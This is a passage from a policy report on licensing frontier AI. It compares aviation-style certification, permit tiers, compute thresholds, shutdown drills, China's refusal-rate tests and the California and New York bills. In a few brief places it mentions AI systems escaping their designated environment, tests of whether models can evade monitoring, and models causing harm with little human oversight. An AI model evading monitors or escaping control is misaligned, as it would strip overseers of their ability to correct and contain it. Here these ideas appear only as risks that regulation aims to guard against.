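The public also seemed receptive. A poll in January 2022 found 52 percent support for a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs, and a different survey in April 2023 found 70 percent. But Congress did not enact the framework. In 2025 the same two senators introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

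### A model's path through *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe*, published in August 2024, adapts the process by which the FAA certifies a new type of aircraft. A company must get a Training Authorization before it trains a model with more computing power than the law's threshold. The company describes the model, provides a training timetable and estimates how the model's capabilities will develop. The regulator also verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. There is no model to test yet, so this stage works much like the development license of 2023.

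While the regulator monitors training, it and the company write a document called the Certification Basis. In it, the regulator lists the requirements the model must meet before the company may deploy it, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets them. As a hypothetical example, the regulator might require that the model give novices no significant help with a biological weapon, and the company might plan a trial like the one with 40 volunteers.

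After training, the company runs the experiments, and the regulator verifies them and checks the results against the list. If the model meets every requirement, the company receives a deployment card that specifies how it may legally deploy the model, along with instructions for keeping the model safe and secure afterwards.

The results the regulator compares with the list need to come from a valid test. If the 40 volunteers produced the same results as before, the regulator would again face a model that is only 65 percent likely to be under the limit, however careful the paperwork. *Certified Safe* offers an agreement made in advance, so the company can't pick a convenient experiment after seeing how the model performs, and the regulator will find it harder to invent new objections at the end. That makes decisions less arbitrary, which answers part of the critics' complaint, but the two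 sides could still agree on a test that predicts nothing.

*Certified Safe* also recommends estimating the model's capabilities at checkpoints during training, to see how predictable and manageable its progress is. If a model keeps surprising the company that is training it, the company probably doesn't understand the model well enough to release it, and the regulator can notice this without a valid test of danger. An accurate forecast is less informative, because a company can correctly predict that its model will be dangerous.

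The main attraction of this approach is aviation's safety record. *Certified Safe* points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with over ten million flights a year. But that count excludes the 346 people killed abroad in 2018 and 2019 in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. The FAA can also draw on a century of accidents when it writes its requirements, and an AI regulator would have no similar record.

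*Certified Safe* acknowledges five challenges. One is writing a list of requirements that is demonstrable, specific and comprehensive. These aims conflict, because a company can demonstrate that its model meets a narrow requirement about one pathogen, but no list of narrow requirements will cover every danger. A requirement that the model be "safe" would cover everything, but nobody could demonstrate that a model met it. Another challenge is creating reliable experiments for each requirement, which again raises the problem of valid tests. The other three are that companies might use a model internally without approval, the compute threshold might be a poor filter, and the process might slow American innovation.

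Three of the recommendations that follow from these challenges are urgent: better evaluation techniques, clearer conditions for deployment, and better ways to track and detect large amounts of computing. According to *Certified Safe*, governments, companies and researchers must act on these early for approval regulation to be effective. The paper is closer to the critics' position than its title suggests, since it treats better tests as a condition for effective licensing. It differs from the critics in calling for preparations to begin at once, with licensing as the goal.

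Congress has not adopted this design either, but the comparison with aviation returned in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Khan's review of OpenAI's blueprint, notes that Anthropic proposed an FAA-style testing regime eight days after OpenAI published the blueprint. Under this regime, the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail.

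### The Center for AI Policy's model law

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *Release* announced a complete draft law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, for members of Congress to use in whole or in part. The center, a Washington organization concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, wanted a new federal agency to run a permit system. The draft sorts AI systems into tiers. The blogger thezvi went through it section by section in *RTFB* and quoted several of its definitions.

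| Tier | Which systems belong to it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | At first, those trained with fewer than 10^24 operations | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At first, those trained with 10^24 or more that don't belong in a higher tier | Register the training plan and test the system every month |
| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose major security risks, or at or very near the frontier | Get permits |
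| Extremely high concern | The agency decides within 12 months | The agency sets deployment rules within 30 months |

The draft sets the line between low and medium concern at a hundredth of the computing power that *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested as a threshold, and thezvi thought this line too low. If a medium-concern model scored 80 percent on any of a set of benchmarks, it would become high concern, and its developer would have to stop training and report to the agency. This is a sensible use of imperfect tests, because it relies only on high scores. But a benchmark of general ability doesn't measure danger, and a developer might want its model to score badly to escape scrutiny. Under the draft, sabotaging a score for that purpose is only a misdemeanor.

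The developer of a high-concern system needs separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. Each permit covers a specific set of machines or a specific model, so a substantial change requires a new application. Developers of narrow systems, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, can use a form of less than two pages.

Three human officials called "AI judges" decide on each application within 60 days. The agency picks them at random, and private technical experts help them. The judges score the application against a list of considerations. For a deployment permit, these include evidence that the system is "robustly aligned" under plausible conditions, the risk that it could spread by itself or help make weapons, and the developer's plan for monitoring it and shutting it down.

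The judges would need a valid test to score the first two of these. The draft instead lets them make an overall judgment, so a strong plan can make up for weak evidence. They can also consider the developer's reputation and its record of forecasting capabilities, and the agency can require insurance. A good reputation is some evidence of care, but thezvi worried that officials could use reputation as a reason to refuse a permit to someone they disliked, such as Elon Musk, or to keep newcomers out. The critics' charge of arbitrary approvals is stronger against this draft than against *Certified Safe*, where the company at least knows the requirements in advance.

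Open-weight models would do especially badly, because nobody can trace every copy or shut them all down. The draft tells the judges not to refuse such models automatically and to consider the benefits of open development, but thezvi concluded that a high-concern open-weight model could not pass if the judges took the considerations seriously.

A developer that loses can go to an appeals board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. In thezvi's view, this protects against the less harmful mistake, because a wrongful approval could do far more harm than a wrongful refusal. If the judges and the board each wrongly approved one dangerous model in ten, and made their mistakes independently, allowing appeals would raise the chance of a wrongful approval from 10 to 19 percent. If they also each wrongly refused one safe model in five, appeals would reduce the chance of a wrongful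 final refusal from 20 to 4 percent. Jules Robins, who also read the draft, thought it did lean toward caution, because disputes within the agency favored refusal and a second official could challenge the agency's head for not being cautious enough.

The agency could make permits harder to get almost at will but would need formal findings to make them easier to get, which a reader commenting on *RTFB* called a "one-way ratchet". Anyone who wanted to loosen a rule would bear the burden of proof, even if the rule had turned out to be useless.

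For extremely high-concern systems, the agency would consider whether the developer has mathematical proofs of alignment and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to replicate by itself. thezvi thought no such system could meet these standards with the methods of the time, and took the tier to mean a ban until better methods existed. Congress would openly be voting for a ban in this case, but the agency would decide which systems to ban.

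The emergency powers would let officials act against an imminent major security risk without completing any tests. They could suspend permits, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier AI work altogether. According to thezvi, the president could declare an emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. Green-Lowe, the center's director, wrote in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. Both accounts can be right if the agency's head could act alone for the first two months. Such powers are a useful safeguard against mistaken approvals, but they also let officials override the permit system on their own judgment.

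A LessWrong post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), quotes a news report that the draft had no sponsors in Congress when it came out. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) presented a new version, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. It kept the emergency powers and the federal office but based permits on independent private audits, which would also require valid tests.

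## License criteria that do not depend on capability tests

A licensing authority that can't trust tests of a model can still inspect the company that makes it. Officials can count chips, watch engineers shut a system down, and hire people to try to steal the model's weights. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. These checks may make a dangerous model harder to steal and easier to shut down, though they don't reveal whether a particular model is dangerous.

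| Criterion | What the authority measures | How it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train the model | Chip records and electricity use |
| Security of model weights | How hard the model is to steal | Hired attackers who go after a dummy file |
| Staffing and internal controls | Who can stop a project, and how much AI activity anyone reviews | Interviews, logs and examiners inside the company |
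| Incident reporting | Which incidents the company reports, and how quickly | Comparison with logs and with accounts from victims and whistleblowers |
| Ability to shut down | Minutes until every copy stops | Unannounced drills |
| Insurance or proof of funds | Money available to pay victims | Policies and audited accounts |
| Limits on scale or users | How many people can use the model, and who they are | Account records and identity checks |

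### One company and three licenses

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* relies heavily on criteria like these. It proposes an independent US regulator that would issue separate licenses for computing power, training and applications. These roughly match the stages at which a government could license frontier AI, according to an article in Lawfare: setting up the hardware, training the model and deploying it.

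Suppose a hypothetical company, Alder, plans to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations over 90 days. ControlAI would require a training license for anything above 10^25, so Alder would have to apply before it starts. Its application would need detailed plans for managing the risks of developing and deploying the model, including procedures for shutting it down if those risks become unacceptable. The regulator could check the amount of compute from the number of chips and the length of the run. Judging the plans would be harder, because ControlAI doesn't specify how good they must be.

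The data center that rents chips to Alder would also need a license. To train its model in 90 days, Alder needs about 6.4 × 10^18 useful operations per second, or around 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. ControlAI would require a compute license for data centers above 10^17 operations per second. The operator would have to track its hardware and know its customers, so it could notice if Alder had no training license. Its records would also give the regulator a second account of the training run. If Alder declared 90 days of training but rented the chips for 200, it would have to explain the difference.

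The threshold for this second license is so low that about 100 H100s would reach it, so the license would cover many university clusters. But a data center just below the threshold could perform only about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year at full speed, less than a third of the training-license threshold. To avoid licensed centers, Alder would have to rent from about 160 small ones, and training one model across that many sites would be slow and hard to hide.

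Once the model is finished, Alder wants to sell an assistant that summarizes hospital records. To get an application license, it declares the assistant's purpose and sector, and it still needs any approval that health regulators require. Later products get automatic approval if they are substantially similar and bring no significant increase in capability. Suppose a customer then retrains the model to find flaws in software. Someone must test the model's capability to decide whether the increase is significant, so the third license depends on capability tests, which the first two mostly avoided.

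ControlAI's list of prohibited capabilities also brings back the need for capability tests. Regardless of its training compute, a system must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape its designated environment or improve other AI systems. Developers also must not build it without a robust safety case for any capabilities of concern. In ControlAI's international version of the plan, a regulator could punish violations by revoking licenses, deleting systems and pursuing criminal charges. Inspectors could check the rule against AI improving AI fairly easily, by looking at how Alder's engineers work. But Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that developers increasingly use AI to build its successors, so the rule, taken literally, would halt much of the current work at the leading companies.

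### Why training compute is a weakening guide

A compute threshold determines which models officials look at, so it reduces risk only if large training runs produce the dangerous models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence in December 2026 that this link is weakening. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws. Alder's model would also fall below that threshold.

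Anthropic has called since June for a threshold of 10^25 operations, but a lower threshold only delays the point at which developers can train equally capable models without reaching it. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about two years.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10^25 FLOPs is already too low. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden small developers, who can't absorb the costs as easily as large ones. Kaplan's disclosure weakens his first claim, since some frontier-advancing models were at most ten times above the threshold. The largest may still be well above it. Vladimir Nesov, in a LessWrong reply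 to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), notes that a statement about "most" Claude models doesn't rule out the biggest ones having used more than 10^26.

Sacks's point about small developers is stronger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers one answer, which is to regulate large AI developers instead of particular models. A trigger such as annual research spending would spare most startups, and a company couldn't escape it by training more efficiently. But it would miss a small company with a brilliant new method.

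Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed basing voluntary limits partly on a different number, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that this loss doesn't reflect those later stages at all, although they teach a model to solve problems and write code. The best example for his objection comes from Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, while o3 had a worse loss, about 0.902, but scored 149. A limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first. A company could also make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. Kaplan would add a capability index, tests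 of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, but most of these again depend on capability testing.

Compute records remain useful for finding out who is training what, if they are accurate. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work, including the user, the model and the chip-hours, and that auditors check the logs. They consider their basic method too easy to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tries to deceive the auditors. If Alder kept its chips busy all year, it would perform about 2 × 10^26 operations. Six percent of that is 1.2 × 10^25, enough to hide a whole training run above ControlAI's threshold.

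### Security, internal controls and shutdown

If someone steals the weights, most other license conditions stop working, because the thief won't follow them. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model and described five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states. An authority could require one of these levels and hire attackers to try to steal a dummy file. If they succeed, the company's security is inadequate. This test also provides weaker evidence when a company passes, because a better-funded team might still succeed. The RAND researchers didn't think any company could reach the top level yet, so requiring it at once would be another undeclared ban, while a middle level would leave the weights exposed to the most capable states. Security requirements also can't protect weights that a company has published.

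Internal controls address what happens inside a company before release, including accidents with models that only employees use. The size of a safety team is easy to measure but shows little, since a team of 50 may have no power to delay a launch. An examiner would learn more by asking when the team last delayed one. Anthropic now publishes measurements of how well people can oversee the actions of AI agents on its systems, and plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes stationing independent examiners inside companies, as the government does at major banks and nuclear plants. An examiner who works there every day is harder to fool than an auditor who visits once a year, but may come to share the company's outlook.

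The ability to shut a model down is perhaps the easiest safeguard to test. The regulator could call Alder without warning, order it to stop every running copy and time the response, which would give a definite result, such as 12 minutes. A fast shutdown limits the damage from misuse and from a model that behaves dangerously on known machines, but it doesn't stop stolen copies. Alder's managers might also hesitate to switch off a system that hospitals depend on. ControlAI would let a board of experts within the regulator order a shutdown, so the decision wouldn't rest with the managers alone, and the licensed data center could cut the power if Alder refused.

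### Incident reports and money

Incident reports let a regulator learn from near misses and let other companies fix the same weakness before it does more harm, but only if companies file them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. The company also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about the reporting duty may be part of the reason. A law could reduce that uncertainty by listing the kinds of events companies must report.

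Licensing also gives companies a reason to hide their mistakes, because they fear losing their licenses. If officials treat a long list of incidents as a bad sign, a careful company that records everything may look worse than a careless one. Aviation has partly solved this problem by letting pilots report errors confidentially to NASA and generally sparing them penalties for unintentional violations. An AI authority could do the same for near misses and punish concealment instead. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research and report any material change within four business days.

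ControlAI's plan has no insurance requirement, although the Center for AI Policy's draft law allowed for one. The argument for requiring insurance is that a company can't lose more than it has. If a company is worth $5 billion and an accident with its model would do $500 billion of damage, the company would pay for at most 1 percent of the harm, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident. Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims, and insurers might demand better precautions before selling a policy.

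A license could require AI developers to carry insurance, as the Price-Anderson Act has required of American reactor owners since 1957. Reactor owners now also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and the insurance and the fund together cover about $16 billion. The same law limits their liability, partly because no insurer would cover the worst case. Insurers would have even less evidence for pricing AI risks. Insurance could still work reasonably well for ordinary disasters, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, but it could not compensate anyone after human extinction. A requirement to prove large reserves would also favor the richest developers, who aren't necessarily the most careful.

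### Limits on who may use a model

Restricting access is the most direct way to reduce exposure to a model that nobody fully understands. *Check Before Launch*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, proposes tiered releases in which trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get a model first, so that they can repair weaknesses before criminals can use it to find them. The Center for American Progress points to a recent example, OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

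Alder's regulator might limit the company to 5,000 verified users for the first two months. The regulator could check compliance from account records, although users may share or resell their access, and a stolen account looks legitimate. The limit would work well against harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. It would work against biological weapons only if the identity checks were good, since one malicious user could be enough. It would not prevent theft of the model or restrict Alder's own use of it.

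### Waiting for scientific consensus and public support

Some people want a ban that no individual company could get lifted by meeting conditions. The Superintelligence Statement, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. Its early signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

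Neither public support nor scientific consensus is a capability test. Public support can be measured through an election, a vote in Congress or a series of polls. Scientific consensus is harder to measure because somebody must decide who counts as an expert and how much agreement is enough. The result could also depend on the wording of the survey question, as it did in the AI Impacts survey.

The conditions also don't remove the need for tests. Before a ban can apply, officials have to recognize that a project would produce superintelligence, which the statement describes as able to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Scientists are unlikely to agree that such a system is safe without tests or a theory they trust. The statement mainly changes the default, so that development stays illegal as long as experts disagree and no official has to approve or refuse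 an individual company on weak evidence. That makes the rule less arbitrary than many licensing schemes, but only because it blocks every developer, including those whose systems would have been safe.

### Paperwork and what it can achieve

Critics worry that checkable criteria reward paperwork. A company can write an excellent risk plan, hire a large compliance department and still release a dangerous model. An article from the Cato Institute, which opposes approval requirements for AI, argues that such decisions should at least rest on technical grounds tied to specific risks, not on broad concerns about perceived capacity or computing power. ARI has a similar worry but reaches a different conclusion, warning that without outside assurance, AI safety rests on "developer-made promises".

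The worry is justified for plans and policies that nobody tries out. It is much weaker for shutdown drills and staged theft attempts, because these test what the company can do rather than how good its documents are.

But even good drills don't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. If well-run companies are as likely as badly run ones to build a dangerous model, refusing licenses to the badly run ones screens out dangerous models no better than refusing licenses at random.

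License conditions can also reduce the harm that a dangerous model does. The earlier example assumed a loss of 1000 from releasing a dangerous model, so a 1 percent chance of danger means an expected loss of 10 per model. If security, shutdown and access rules together reduce that expected loss by a tenth, they are worth 1 per model, and the authority should require them as long as they cost less than that. At a 0.1 percent chance of danger, they are worth only 0.1. These numbers are invented, but an authority can use the same reasoning to defend such conditions without claiming to know which models are dangerous.

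A government could also impose the same conditions through ordinary law and fine companies that break them. The best reason to attach them to a license is that drug companies produced evidence much more reliably before approval than after it. Similarly, Alder is much more likely to fix its shutdown system in March if it can't launch in April until the system is fixed.

### Broad principles first, detailed rules later

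An authority that adopts such conditions must also decide how precisely to write them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with rules, such as a duty to follow a particular evaluation protocol. Rules are more predictable for developers and easier for officials to enforce, but they can go out of date quickly and encourage companies to follow the wording of a requirement rather than its purpose. Principles adapt better, but they leave companies less certain about what is required and create more work for whoever enforces them.

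They recommend that governments start mainly with principles, have regulators and outside parties supervise closely how developers apply them, and urgently build up expertise. The requirements should probably become more like rules over time. This depends on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
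- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

Most of these assumptions look right for late 2026, but the sixth is doubtful where nobody can measure the danger. Even without a written rule, an official can probably judge whether Alder's locks and logs are adequate, but it is much less clear that the official can judge whether its methods for controlling a new model will work. The last assumption fits large companies better than small ones.

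The approach also suits supervision better than licensing. A supervisor who finds Alder's security poor can tell the company to improve it and come back in a month. An official who refuses a license because a model isn't "safe and secure" has given a reason that could apply to any model, so the refusal is again open to the charge of arbitrariness. Schuett and colleagues accept that some requirements could already be written as rules. Shutdown times, reporting deadlines and customer checks are good candidates because officials can state them in numbers now, without knowing how dangerous a model is.

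### China's filing system

China went straight to detailed rules. Since August 2023, a company there has had to complete a security assessment and file with the government before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. Although this is called a "filing", officials can test the model themselves and send the application back, so it is already a licensing requirement. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets the numerical requirements.

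| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. The other tests mainly concern content. The standard lists 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. A 2024 forerunner also told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make weapons, but set no pass rate for any of these.

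The Chinese system shows that a government can make numerical tests a condition of release on a large scale. Its tests are probably fairly valid for their purpose, because they directly measure what the government wants to prevent, which is a model producing forbidden sentences. In a test for help with a cyberattack, officials also have to predict what somebody will do with the answer. The pass rates would also be too lenient for catastrophic risks. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable for offensive remarks but not for working instructions to make a weapon.

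The company compiles its own question bank, so it can train the model on similar questions. The rules also exempt AI that a company doesn't offer to the public. If Alder were Chinese, it could train its model and use it internally to build a stronger one without filing anything under them.

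## California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

Legislators in California and New York tried to stop dangerous releases without creating a licensing authority. Their bills prohibited releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe. The developer would judge the risk first, and if the state's attorney general disagreed and sued, a court would decide. Officials wouldn't need a valid test at release because they wouldn't be approving the model, but someone would still have to decide which risks were unreasonable. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and New York removed the ban from its RAISE Act in 2026.

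### The duties in SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version the California Legislature passed in August, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

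The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally or recklessly
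- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Harm didn't count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without the model, so a developer could have defended itself with the kind of evidence that Guha and colleagues found on Wikipedia.

Under SB 1047, a company planning to spend $150 million on computing for a covered model would have had to protect the weights from theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions where necessary, before training the model. The protocol would have had to describe how the company would test for unreasonable risk and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it.

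Once the model was trained, the company had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not release the model, and could use it internally only for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Many licensing designs do not cover internal use, so in this respect the ban was stricter than a license for release.

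However, the company would have had until 30 days after the model's first use or release to send the attorney general its statement of compliance. Employees could have reported concerns sooner, with whistleblower protection under the bill, but otherwise the model would probably have been on the market before any official looked at the evidence.

### The amendments of August 2024

The bill's sponsors originally planned a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Companies would have sent it their full safety protocols and audit reports, and certified under penalty of perjury that they were complying. The division would have employed staff to read these documents, but it would not have licensed models.

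Amendments on August 15 removed the proposed Frontier Model Division from SB 1047. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains the changes on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill. An existing state agency would take over the division's three most important tasks: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. A nine-member board would oversee that work. The attorney general would receive redacted protocols and audit reports and could request the full versions.

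The amendments also weakened the state's power to act before anyone was hurt. Under the earlier text, the attorney general could have sought civil penalties from a company that broke the rules, for example by skipping its tests, even if no harm resulted. The final text allowed these penalties only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $15 million and $45 million for the company above.

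The attorney general could still have asked a court to block a release, but Calvin notes that California courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. To show such a threat before a disaster, the state would have needed convincing evidence that the model was dangerous, which an inconclusive test could not provide.

Another amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Calvin's reason is that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. But the release ban applied whenever there was an unreasonable risk and did not mention care, so a company that had tested diligently and misjudged the result could still have broken the law.

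Anthropic had suggested some of the changes, according to Industry Insider's *Congressional Democrats urge veto of California AI bill*. The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill* reports that the company thought the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

### Untestable duties and the veto

Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, gave the clearest statement of the objection that the bill's duties were untestable, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that there were not yet any standardized evaluations that developers could use to confirm that a system could cause critical harm, and that companies would also have to consider unfinished federal guidance. About a week later, she and seven other House Democrats repeated the point in a letter quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back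 on California's AI bill* (2024), calling the methods for understanding and reducing AI risks "still in their infancy". The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, quoted by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called the bill "overly and arbitrarily restrictive".

Wiener answered Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). He argued that the bill only required the largest developers to run safety tests they had already promised the White House and an international summit in Seoul. Federal officials had published detailed draft guidance, and Wiener argued that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never pass a law. He also rejected licensing, which Sam Altman had recommended, as "overly invasive".

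This is a good defense of the duty to test, since a company can run the best tests available and record the results. It is a much weaker defense of the ban, because a company could run every test it had promised and still not know whether the remaining risk was unreasonable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) gives three main reasons. First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might become just as dangerous, so it could give the public a false sense of security. Second, it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Third, it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Newsom agreed that California could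 not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's first reason looks stronger now that Kaplan has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But that reason can't have been decisive for him, because the year after his veto he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. His second reason applies better to ordinary harms than to catastrophic ones, because someone who wants help with a weapon can ask a general chatbot. His third is closest to Lofgren's objection, though he did not say what evidence would have been enough.

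### What happened to New York's release ban

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), stated that "A large developer shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of the model, except for development and testing. The amended act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the entire earlier article with one that has no such ban.

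| | Passed in June 2025 | In effect from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, plus smaller models distilled from these at a cost above $5 million | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
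| Harm in question | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Release that creates an unreasonable risk | Illegal | Not prohibited |
| Court order against a release | Attorney general may seek one | Not provided for |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

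Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature removed the ban during negotiations. WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill* (2025) reports that lobbyists for AI companies wanted her to drop it because they considered it vague and a threat to innovation. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, replied that a company shouldn't release a model if its own tests show an unreasonable risk. He compared AI developers to tobacco companies that knew cigarettes caused cancer and kept selling them. A super PAC with $100 million in pledges campaigned against the act, and a tech industry group wanted New York to copy California to create "a de facto national standard". President Trump had just signed an order against state AI laws, and Hochul acknowledged that it was part of her decision.

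Hochul's opening offer repeated the text of SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators won back faster incident reports, more detailed safety plans and a new state office, but not the ban. They gave it up in a political deal before any court could interpret it, so nobody established that it was unworkable.

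Hochul did sign the ban. On December 19, 2025, she signed the June 2025 text under an agreement to amend it later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That text was due to take effect 90 days later, on March 19, 2026. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* dates her signature on the amendments to March 27, so the ban may formally have been in effect for about a week. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the ban was removed. It also lists an audit requirement among the deletions, but the June text contains none.

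### The RAISE Act from January 2027

Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework that describes in detail how they handle catastrophic risks. It must cover how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they review their safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played. They must also send the new office in the Department of Financial Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

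Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But three of the four kinds of incident count only after some harm has occurred. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody had been hurt yet, the developer would not have to report the theft itself. The June 2025 text would have required a report if there was demonstrable evidence that the theft increased the risk of critical harm. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* criticized this weakness in Hochul's draft, and most of it survived. The state will therefore not hear about many near misses that it could learn from.

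The RAISE Act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts and has nothing to do with safety. A company that fails to file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

A weak form of the release ban remains, because the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. If the framework promises not to release a model above a certain threshold without specified safeguards, releasing one without them becomes illegal. A court can enforce a written promise much more easily than it can measure a risk. But the company chooses the promise and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A cautious company could therefore face more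 legal risk than a careless one that promised very little.

### Why disclosure and audits won

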